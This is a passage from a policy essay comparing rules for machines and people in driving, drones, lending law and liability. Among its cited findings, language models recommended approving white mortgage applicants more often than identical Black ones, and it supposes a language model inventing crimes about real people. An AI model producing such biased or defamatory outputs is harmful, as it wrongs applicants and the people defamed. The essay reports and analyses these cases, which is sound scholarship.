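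The reports have made it possible to compare crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers trips by Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Its human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same cities, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drove most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The 85 percent figure has a wide margin of error because such crashes were rare.

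The researchers worked for Waymo, although the crash reports they used are public. The human average they used for comparison includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The study also covers ordinary streets in a few mostly sunny cities. These caveats seem unlikely to explain away a difference of 85 or 92 percent, but they limit where the result applies.

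Deaths are much harder to compare. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that driverless cars haven't covered enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash or death per 100 million miles, depending on the measure, so even human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to go. If people die at a rate of r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that a fleet with no deaths is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance has to fall to 5 percent:

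**miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r**

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that comes to about 275 million miles without a single death.

### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), also of RAND, argued in *The Enemy of Good* that requiring driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers before allowing them on the road, as some people want, would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer, under different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. Allowing them earlier saved more lives under nearly all of these assumptions. Over several decades the difference was small in some scenarios, but in others it came to more than half a million lives.

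Part of the gain is immediate. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars that are 10 percent safer do a fifth of the driving instead, 800 fewer people die each year. The rest comes from learning, because cars that drive more should improve sooner.

The argument is sound if the cars are 10 percent safer, but a regulator would struggle to find out whether they are. A calculation like the one above shows that detecting a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take roughly 25 billion miles of driving. Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner, so a regulator would have to rely on them and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. Early deployment can also backfire. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after the San Francisco crash had kept them off the road for months, and any improvements that might have come from driving during those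 months were lost.

Waymo's cars appear to pass either test for serious injuries on the streets where its results hold, so the choice between 10 and 75 percent may no longer matter much there. It still matters for companies with worse records and for conditions, such as snow, in which driverless cars have driven little.

### When the machine gains the missing ability

When a limit exists because a machine lacks some ability, it loses that justification once the machine acquires the ability. Whether the limit then goes away depends partly on how the rule is worded. The proposed Part 108 would bar a drone from Class B and C airspace unless it can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting. A drone with good enough sensors would meet that condition without any change to the rule. Part 107 instead requires unaided human eyesight, so even a drone with perfect radar would need a waiver to fly out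 of sight. Rule-makers who expect machines to improve should specify the ability they want and how to test it, and leave the method open.

Tests have to match the conditions in which a car or drone will operate. A car that passes a test on dry streets in Phoenix may not be able to handle ice, and a drone that avoids planes may still hit a crane. Software can also lose an ability much faster than people do. A bad update could affect every car in a fleet overnight, whereas drivers' eyesight fails one driver at a time, so crash reporting is worth keeping after a permit is granted.

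Gaining an ability can also add to a machine's duties. A drone that could detect every aircraft around it would no longer need a person watching from the ground, which would remove the case for the line-of-sight rule. But it would also remove the best reason for excusing the drone from giving way. The drone could detect a plane whose pilot probably couldn't see it, and it could stop in midair. It should therefore yield to almost all other aircraft, under the same principle that already gives balloons the right of way over gliders.

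## The right to a human decision in lending

People restrict loan software because it may be wrong or unfair, and because a person may be owed a human judgment even when the software is right. Only the first reason depends on how well the software works, so good performance may not be enough to justify loosening its limits, although it can be for a driverless car.

In 2019 some couples complained that the husband had received a far higher limit than his wife on the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued in the United States, and that staff could only blame the algorithm. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it faulted the card's customer service and transparency. If the department was right, the software did not discriminate unlawfully, but the second reason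 for a human decision still applied because nobody the customers spoke to could explain their limits.

### What a correct refusal means

Many of the people a lender correctly refuses would have repaid the loan. Suppose the lender earns G on a loan that the borrower repays, loses L on one that the borrower doesn't, and puts the chance of default at p. It expects to make money only if (1 − p) × G is more than p × L, which means

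**p < G ÷ (G + L)**

If a lender gains $500 (G) when a loan is repaid and loses $5,000 (L) when the borrower defaults, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 9.1 percent. It would therefore refuse an applicant with a 15 percent risk, although 85 of every 100 such applicants would repay. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 15 percent of the people who receive it default, it doesn't show which of them will.

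An applicant in this group can fairly say that the lender judged a category and never looked at them. The dignity argument starts from this complaint and holds that people are entitled to put their case to somebody who understands what a refusal would mean for them and who has to answer for the decision. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, similarly argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. They reject the common argument that human judgment is so flawed that replacing it with a machine must be an improvement.

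The best-known critique is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by the law professor Huq, which is mainly about government decisions such as bail and welfare. Huq considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the wish to be treated as an individual. He finds none sufficient, and would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on the article in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

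The critique is strongest against the claim that human lenders treat applicants as individuals. A loan officer also works from categories, such as people in a certain trade or people who have moved house often, and has usually learned them from far fewer cases than a model has. If sorting people into types is an insult, human lenders have long done it too. The officer's stated reason may not be the real one either, and nobody can check by rerunning the officer's decision with one fact changed.

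The critique is weaker against the claim to be heard. An applicant who missed payments during a stay in hospital wants someone to take that into account, and a score with no field for it can't reflect it. But this claim doesn't require a human to make the first decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose a right to challenge decisions, including those on loans, modeled on due process. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing European right has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. Adam-Prassl argues that putting a person in the loop is no longer enough and that the law should support human agency in other ways.

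The argument from dignity is also weaker for lending than for bail. A bank doesn't claim to judge anyone's character on behalf of the state, and no one has a general right to a loan. Some applicants may prefer a machine, particularly if they expect a loan officer to be prejudiced against them.

### Article 22 and two court rulings

European law had a version of this right long before machine learning. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from judging people's behavior solely by automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the idea to other decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept it as Article 22.

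Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based "solely" on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such an effect. A decision still counts as solely automated if a person approves every score without thinking, according to the 2017 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities.

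A lender may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the result. So a lender that fits one of these exceptions can automate every first decision, provided that refused applicants can then have a human review it.

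The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted the article in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to pay. A lender had refused a consumer a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions.

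The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender can't explain the score and the credit bureau, which can, doesn't make the lending decision. The ruling doesn't define how much reliance counts as strong, so it's unclear whether Article 22 covers the bureau when a lender weighs the score alongside payslips and an interview.

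The second ruling concerned a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused it to a customer known as CK because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK asked how the check had worked. In February 2025 the court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

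The court suggested that a company might explain a result by describing how different personal data would have changed it, for example that the applicant would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company can't refuse to disclose information just by claiming it is a trade secret. The company has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

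CK's case shows why an explanation can matter even to someone who cares only about accuracy. If a person with a good record fails a check for a 10-euro contract, there has probably been an error, and without an explanation the person can't tell which fact to correct.

### Newer European rules and the attempt to change Article 22

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which governments had to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids the difficulty with the word "solely" because its protections apply if a credit assessment involves any automated processing of personal data. The applicant may then ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that used automated processing must also disclose this when it refuses an application. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages.

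If a loan officer considers a score and then refuses a loan, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, but the directive still applies. A lender therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a nominal human reviewer. The directive lets the lender automate the first decision and doesn't give the applicant a right to a different outcome.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders will have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties address the first reason for restricting the software, since they apply whether or not any applicant complains.

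These AI Act rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment approved that June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Barczentewicz, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Until then, European loan applicants have to rely mostly on data protection and consumer credit law.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen it as part of a package of amendments to EU data law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have changed the test for whether automation is necessary for a contract, so that it no longer mattered whether an employee could make the same decision. At present, a bank that wants to approve loans in seconds faces the argument that automation isn't necessary, because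 an employee could make the decisions more slowly.

The member states' governments partly resisted the Commission's change. Their draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right "not to be subject to" automated decisions. It kept the point about necessity only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding by itself. Barczentewicz, who supported the Commission's change, thinks the Council's draft lost useful clarity. An earlier Council draft had appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

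On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl expects it to have one in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). For now, Article 22 remains as the EU adopted it.

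Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed British organizations to make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, Rijo reports. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British lender therefore no longer has to find an exception before it automates ordinary loan decisions. Applicants can still ask for a human and contest the outcome, and these safeguards are much like those EU law requires when a lender relies on the applicant's consent, so the legal difference may have less effect in practice.

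### How US law treats scores and judgment

American law gives loan applicants no general right to a human decision. Whether a person or a machine decides, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to tell refused applicants the specific main reasons, or that they may ask for them. The lender must do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it can't cite only its internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

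Regulation B distinguishes between methods of deciding, and its rule on age is looser for statistical scoring systems than for other methods. A scoring system qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if a lender built it from data on past applicants, validated it by accepted statistical methods and revalidates it from time to time. Every other method counts as a "judgmental system".

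| Use of the applicant's age | Validated scoring system | Judgmental system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 62 | The lender may use age as a predictive factor. | The lender may consider age only to assess something relevant to credit, such as how long until the applicant's income falls at retirement. |
| 62 or over | Applicants must score at least as well on age as the most favored younger group. | The same restriction applies, and the lender may also use age in the applicant's favor. |

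The reason is that a lender can check whether a scorecard's use of age predicts default, and validating the scorecard does this. An officer's feeling that 23-year-olds are unreliable has not been tested in this way, and it is hard to tell apart from prejudice.

The rule depends on validation, though, not on whether a person or a machine does the scoring. A clerk who adds up points on a validated paper scorecard falls under the looser rule. A language model that reads applications and recommends an answer appears to count as a judgmental system until the lender has validated it.

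Regulation B has also let people challenge lending practices that harm a protected group without a sufficient business reason, even if the harm was unintended. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed to end this kind of claim, known as disparate impact. The change would matter most for automated lending, because a model that isn't given an applicant's race can still produce a large racial gap, and intent is hard to prove from a model's weights. Some states are adding regulation instead. California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses' duties under them begin on 1 January 2027.

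### Whether automated lending is more accurate or fairer

The main studies are American and cover loans made between 2009 and 2021, so the software involved is now out of date. They are still the best comparisons of machines with human lenders.

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues looked for gaps in mortgage interest rates that risk couldn't explain. The government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many American mortgages and charge for the risk according to a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. The lender bears little of the remaining risk of default, so two borrowers in the same cell of the grid should pay about the same rate, whatever their race.

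In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than other borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan, and 3.6 basis points more when refinancing. That version became well known for finding that the gap was about 40 percent smaller at online (fintech) lenders. The published version found similar gaps at fintech and other lenders for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller fintech gaps only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. An algorithm can remove a loan officer's prejudice and still charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

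Automation did better at widening access. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government guaranteed emergency loans to small firms through the Paycheck Protection Program. Private lenders therefore took no credit risk, but they still chose whom to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that fintech lenders made about 17 percent of these loans but about 54 percent of those to Black-owned businesses. The difference was larger in places with more racial animus.

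Firms that turn to online lenders may differ from others in many ways, so that comparison alone proves little. The stronger evidence is that conventional banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their own processing. Fraud may also complicate the findings. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) found that suspicious loans were concentrated at certain fintech lenders, but Howell and colleagues concluded that differences in fraud couldn't fully explain their own results. The program also provides little evidence about judging risk, because lenders had no risk to assess.

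*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a car lender that randomly assigned applications to an algorithm or human underwriters. The algorithm's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable than the underwriters' and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any of the other comparisons, though it comes from a single lender. Profit, however, measures the lender's success. Borrowers have reason to welcome higher profit if it comes from refusing bad risks, but not if it comes from charging good ones more.

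*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used a traditional statistical model and a more flexible machine-learning model to predict defaults on more than nine million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The machine-learning model was more accurate, but it lowered the estimated risk for about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers and only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market, it slightly increased the total number of people who got loans but widened the gaps in interest rates between groups. The study didn't include human lenders, so it shows what may happen when a lender upgrades its model, but it doesn't show the effect of replacing staff with a model.

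Part of the problem is that some payment history was never recorded, and a better model can't recover it. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, estimated that credit scores were about 5 percent less accurate for minority applicants and about 10 percent less accurate for people on low incomes, largely because their credit files contained less information.

Language models can reintroduce racial discrimination into lending because they are trained on what people write about each other. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several models 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and varied only the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended approving white applicants 8.5 percent more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. At a low credit score of 640,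 they recommended approving about 95 percent of white applicants and less than 80 percent of Black applicants.

Adding an instruction to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates, but a lender has to know about a bias before it can write the instruction. The models were from 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers also told the models each applicant's race, which a real loan file usually wouldn't include. The method is useful because a lender can run thousands of paired applications through its own software in an afternoon, which it can't do with its loan officers.

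### Whether human review improves the decision

Reconsidering refusals is hard, as the earlier example shows. If a reviewer approves 40 of 100 refused applicants with a 15 percent risk of default, and chooses no better than chance, about six will default and the lender will lose $13,000. The lender makes money only if no more than three of the 40 default, and to choose that well the reviewer needs information that the score didn't use.

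In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found at least one possible error that could have affected their score, and correcting the errors moved about 5 percent of participants into a better credit tier. A reviewer who learns that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name has a good reason to overrule the score.

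Discretion can help in business lending too. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) describes a randomized experiment with companies that sell to other businesses on credit. Those that could adjust the software's recommendation got better results than those that couldn't. The companies often knew their customers, whereas a reviewer at an online consumer lender doesn't know the applicants.

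Loan officers sometimes misuse their knowledge. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied more than 240,000 applications at a European bank that paid its officers by the volume of loans they made. The bank's software set the cutoff, but the officers entered the data. When an application fell just short, they tended to re-enter it with different figures until it passed. Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often, so the officers' involvement, though genuine, made the decisions worse.

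Evidence from bail hearings suggests that human reviewers differ greatly in how well they judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined cases in which judges overruled a risk score. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and most of those did no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information the score lacked and reacted less to a single striking fact. A person with a right to human review could get either kind of reviewer.

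A score can also change what the human is trying to do. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or government home-improvement loans. People who saw a risk score predicted defaults more accurately, but they also became more cautious, and this shift reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. Because the loans were meant to help people, the more accurate predictions didn't produce better decisions. Professionals, unlike these participants, might have kept the program's purpose in mind.

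Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't perform the role these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations and overrule good ones. Human oversight also makes it easier to justify using a faulty system, and shifts blame to people who have little control over it. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

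This criticism applies to Article 22, which gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out. The AI Act is somewhat better, because it requires developers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, to watch for their own tendency to defer to it, and to disregard its output. But knowing about this tendency doesn't reliably prevent it. The dignity argument holds up better, since applicants may be owed a hearing even if it rarely changes the result, but a reviewer who has ninety seconds per file and never speaks to the applicant doesn't provide one.

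Lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they can't tell when a reviewer upholds a wrong refusal. To test whether its reviewers help, a lender could approve a small random sample of refused applicants and compare their default rate with that of the applicants its reviewers had chosen to approve. In the example above, the lender would lose an average of $325 on each randomly approved loan, or about $130,000 on a sample of 400. That is a lot for a credit union but little for a national bank, and a regulator could publish the results for everyone.

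## Is it principled to single out machines

Most of the reasons for limiting machines in trading, on Wikipedia and in the air are versions of one general argument:

1. Written rules for people rely on unwritten limits. People are slow, their time costs money, they get tired and they fear punishment.
2. Automation removes these unwritten limits.
3. The same written rule therefore permits more harm when machines act under it.
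4. A tighter limit on machines restores the original balance.

The argument also works only if the original balance was worth having, an assumption its supporters often leave out. It doesn't cover the claim that a refused borrower is owed a human hearing, since that claim doesn't depend on how much harm the software does.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden 2007) explains how unwritten limits work. Surden calls them "latent structural constraints", meaning limits of current technology that happen to make an activity too difficult to do on a large scale. American court files, for example, were open to the public and often contained Social Security numbers and financial details. But anyone who wanted those details had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. When courts put searchable files online, that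 protection disappeared although no privacy law had changed, an effect Surden compares to repealing a law.

Suppose searching one paper file costs a thief $100 in time and travel, and one file in a thousand contains details the thief can sell for $50. The average search brings in five cents, so it isn't worth doing. If software cuts the cost to one cent a file, searching a million files costs $10,000 and brings in $50,000, even though the thief is no greedier and the written rule is the same.

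Legislators easily overlook this kind of protection because there is no problem to fix while it works. Surden therefore warns against treating the lack of a law as evidence that legislators meant to leave people unprotected. This argument supports the claim that written rules rely on unwritten limits, at least when the limit is cost.

The other unwritten limits are less dependable. Slowness restrains one person more than it restrains a company that can hire five hundred clerks. Fatigue limits how much people do but also makes their work worse, so a machine that never tires may do more harm in total but less per action.

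Automation doesn't always remove these limits either. TomWikiAssist, the AI agent that Wikipedia blocked, edited at about the pace of a person. Software also costs money to run. It can keep a complete record of what it did, which makes some kinds of wrongdoing easier to detect.

Even when automation does remove the limits, an increase in total harm isn't enough to justify a restriction. If a program does 100 times as much work as a person and causes a tenth as much harm each time, total harm rises tenfold while harm per task falls by 90 percent. The program is probably an improvement if the extra tasks are deliveries that people want, but not if they are searches through strangers' court files.

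### Whether the old balance was worth restoring

The difficulty of searching paper files protected people from thieves, but it also made it harder for a tenant to check on a landlord or a reporter to compare judges' sentences. It never stopped a company that could afford to send someone to the records office. Nobody had chosen this balance, so there is little reason to assume it was right.

Surden similarly argues that practical barriers block good and bad behavior alike, so simply rebuilding them by law would lose many of the new technology's benefits. Surden recommends a principle of "least constraint", under which society keeps preventing behavior it knows to be undesirable and permits the rest. For court files, this could mean removing Social Security numbers before publication and leaving everything else searchable.

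Surden's main example is the radio tag that shops can attach to goods. A tag with a unique number could let a stranger link a discarded soda can to the person who bought it. Surden suggests that legislators could ban such linking before the tags become common, or require encryption in every tag. Both measures would apply to anyone trying to read the tags, with or without automation. So Surden's account strongly supports the claim that technology can weaken a rule even when its wording stays the same, but gives much less support to a separate rule for machines.

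People also benefit from unwritten leniency. A driver doing 67 miles an hour in a 65 zone may be safe and will rarely get a ticket. A driverless car programmed never to exceed the limit is under a tighter rule in practice, even though the posted limit is the same for both. Restoring the original balance would then mean loosening the machine's rule.

### Fear of punishment

Surden uses a standard idea from economics to explain why laws deter people. Someone will tend to break a law if the gain is greater than the expected penalty:

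**expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of conviction × size of the penalty**

The threat of prison doesn't deter a program, so it has to deter someone else. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from a related problem. Many laws make liability depend on intent, and Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. If the law ignored this, people might escape liability by letting a program act for them.

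One proposal is to treat AI programs as risky agents working for people. Courts would presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and would require reasonable care from the people and companies that design, train and use it. Work that demands more than reasonable care, such as managing a client's money, would keep its higher standard. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

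This approach is sometimes stricter on machines than on people. In the United States, a public figure who sues a person for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a language model invents crimes, Ayres and Balkin would make its designers liable for carelessness in designing or training it. They defend the difference on the grounds that the lenient rule exists so that people aren't frightened out of speaking, and a program has no freedom of speech to lose.

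People speak and work through programs, and a designer who fears lawsuits may block lawful answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin conclude that listeners' interests don't justify a test based on the program's state of mind. That seems right, but the risk of users losing lawful answers is still a reason to keep any limit on the program small.

If the firm behind a program is liable, the program's lack of fear may not matter much. A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test its software and install a stop function. This is a good reply to the general argument, but it has several weaknesses.

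Penalties have to grow with the number of offenses. Suppose a false invoice brings in $1,000 and carries a one in ten chance of a $20,000 fine. The expected fine is $2,000, so a person who sends one invoice would lose money on average. A company whose program sends 10,000 takes in $10 million. If the regulator treats them all as one offense, the company can pay the $20,000 and keep almost everything. Separate fines for a tenth of the invoices would come to $20 million, which is enough to deter a large company but not one with $1 million in the bank.

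The firm may also be hard to find. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to people or firms without making the agent a legal person. That would help a court decide who should answer for the agent, but someone would still have to identify that person or firm.

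A third weakness is that fining the firm doesn't bring back the protection that employees provide against fraud. A fraud that needs 30 employees needs all 30 to take part and keep quiet. If each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is about 4 percent. If a manager uses software instead, none of those employees is there to refuse or report the fraud.

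O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law, which could replace some of those refusals. An agent that won't forge an invoice is like a car that can't exceed 100 miles an hour, another of Surden's examples. Both designs prevent the offense rather than relying on a later penalty. This works only if the agent still obeys the law when its owner wants it to break the law.

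Fines and lawsuits also do little to prevent unintended harm. Knight Capital had a strong financial reason to avoid losing $460 million, but its router still had no working limit. Operating limits are most useful for sudden faults like Knight's, for losses larger than the firm can pay, and for agents whose owners are hard to trace.

### The case for equal rules

Ryan Abbott, a law professor and the author of *The Reasonable Robot*, thinks the law should treat people and AI more neutrally when they do the same work. His concern is that unequal rules can mean the work goes to whichever of the two does it worse. In the BRINK interview *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, he says the neutrality isn't for the machine's sake, since AI has no moral claim to rights.

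Some rules favor machines. An American restaurant pays payroll tax when it employs a cashier but not when it uses a machine to take orders, so it may automate the job even if the machine is slightly less efficient. Abbott proposes taxing labor less and capital more.

Accident law tends to favor people over machines. A driver who causes a crash usually pays only if a reasonable driver would have avoided it, but Abbott says machines, as commercial products, generally face a stricter standard. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance and courts find them negligent in three, while driverless cars have five crashes over the same distance and their makers must pay for all of them. At $100,000 a crash, the human drivers pay $300,000 and the makers pay $500,000. The makers' higher liability raises the price of driverless cars, even though they crash half as often.

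The example shows why Abbott objects, but it also shows that the victims of the other seven human crashes get nothing from the drivers. Making human drivers pay for more of their crashes would also remove the inequality. The gap may be smaller than Abbott suggests, too. Ayres and Balkin note that American law decides whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is fairly close to asking whether the designer was reasonable.

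Abbott expects the standard to change eventually. Once driverless cars are the normal way to travel, a person might still be allowed to drive but be liable for any accident a driverless car would have avoided.

Lobel, in *The Case for Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that the law should sometimes require automation. Where AI outperforms humans, people would have a right to demand it and institutions would have a duty to use it. Lobel sees a paradox in current rules, which tend to require human intervention most strictly when the stakes are highest, even if AI would be safer. A missed cancer harms a patient just as badly whether a doctor or a program missed it, and a rule that keeps out the better program is partly responsible for the additional missed cancers.

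Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that governments should compare software with the people who do the job now, not with a flawless official. People forget things, get tired, favor some groups over others and go along with their colleagues. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), an essay for The Regulatory Review, they point to the US tax agency's backlog of as many as 35 million returns, which it planned to tackle by hiring up to 10,000 people. A taxpayer who waits a year for a refund has been harmed by human slowness, though nobody would count the delay as an error.

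Their proposal is cautious. Officials would have to state the goal precisely, have relevant and current data, and show in each case that the software improved on existing practice. Putting the burden of proof on the software is reasonable when it would replace thousands of separate judgments at once, but it isn't neutral, because existing staff don't have to pass the same test.

In *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, Hardoon (2026) argues for "entity agnostic" governance, which would measure people and software by the same properties, such as how stable their decisions are and how easily someone can observe and correct them. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, gives the example of call centers. Companies expect full transcripts, continuous monitoring and a stop function for an AI voice agent, but check only a few of the calls that people handle. Under Hardoon's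 proposal, people would face fatigue monitoring, bias audits and limits on their authority. Hardoon admits that workers and unions would resist, and that labor costs could rise.

Equal monitoring would burden people more than programs. An employee whose every pause is recorded loses some privacy and probably enjoys the job less, while a program loses nothing. A company could find the weak points in a mixed system, as Hardoon wants, by checking the results of human work more often, without tracking each person's alertness all day.

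These writers are right that a machine's flaws don't justify a limit if we accept the same flaws in people. But Solove and Matsumi point out that combining people with software can draw attention to whatever the software measures and away from moral questions. Comparing error rates would miss this effect.

The error rate per file doesn't account for scale. A program that makes half as many mistakes per file as a person but handles a thousand times as many files makes 500 times as many mistakes. Copies of one program may also all be wrong on the same day. An equal standard for harm can therefore require different operating limits, just as one standard for bridge safety gives trucks and bicycles different weight limits. The case for equal rules succeeds against limits based only on the actor being a machine, but not against limits based on a difference in speed, number or ability.

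### Whether machines owe better explanations

The most detailed philosophical debate about equal treatment is over how well humans and machines should have to explain their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that people ask too much of software because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. People often don't know why they decided something, and they invent plausible reasons afterwards. For example, a loan officer may cite an applicant's income when the real cause was the applicant's suit and a good first impression.

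Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but disagree with demands to expose a program's inner workings. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways to explain what a system does. From the "design stance", one explains a chess computer's move by how its program works. From the "intentional stance", one treats the computer as a rational agent and explains the move by its apparent beliefs and aims, for example that it gave up a pawn to protect its queen. When a person refuses a loan, an intentional explanation is normally enough, and nobody asks how the person's brain produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that software should meet the same standard.

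Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with two arguments. One uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and the stability software pushed the nose down. On the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. This explanation omits the most important fact, that the design relied heavily on one sensor.

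Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations can matter for people too. If someone with a neurological disorder shouts insults involuntarily, the disorder explains it better than any intention does. But engineers can usually inspect and change a program far more easily than anyone can a brain, and the people who control a design are also responsible for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this justifies asking for more explanation of programs than of people.

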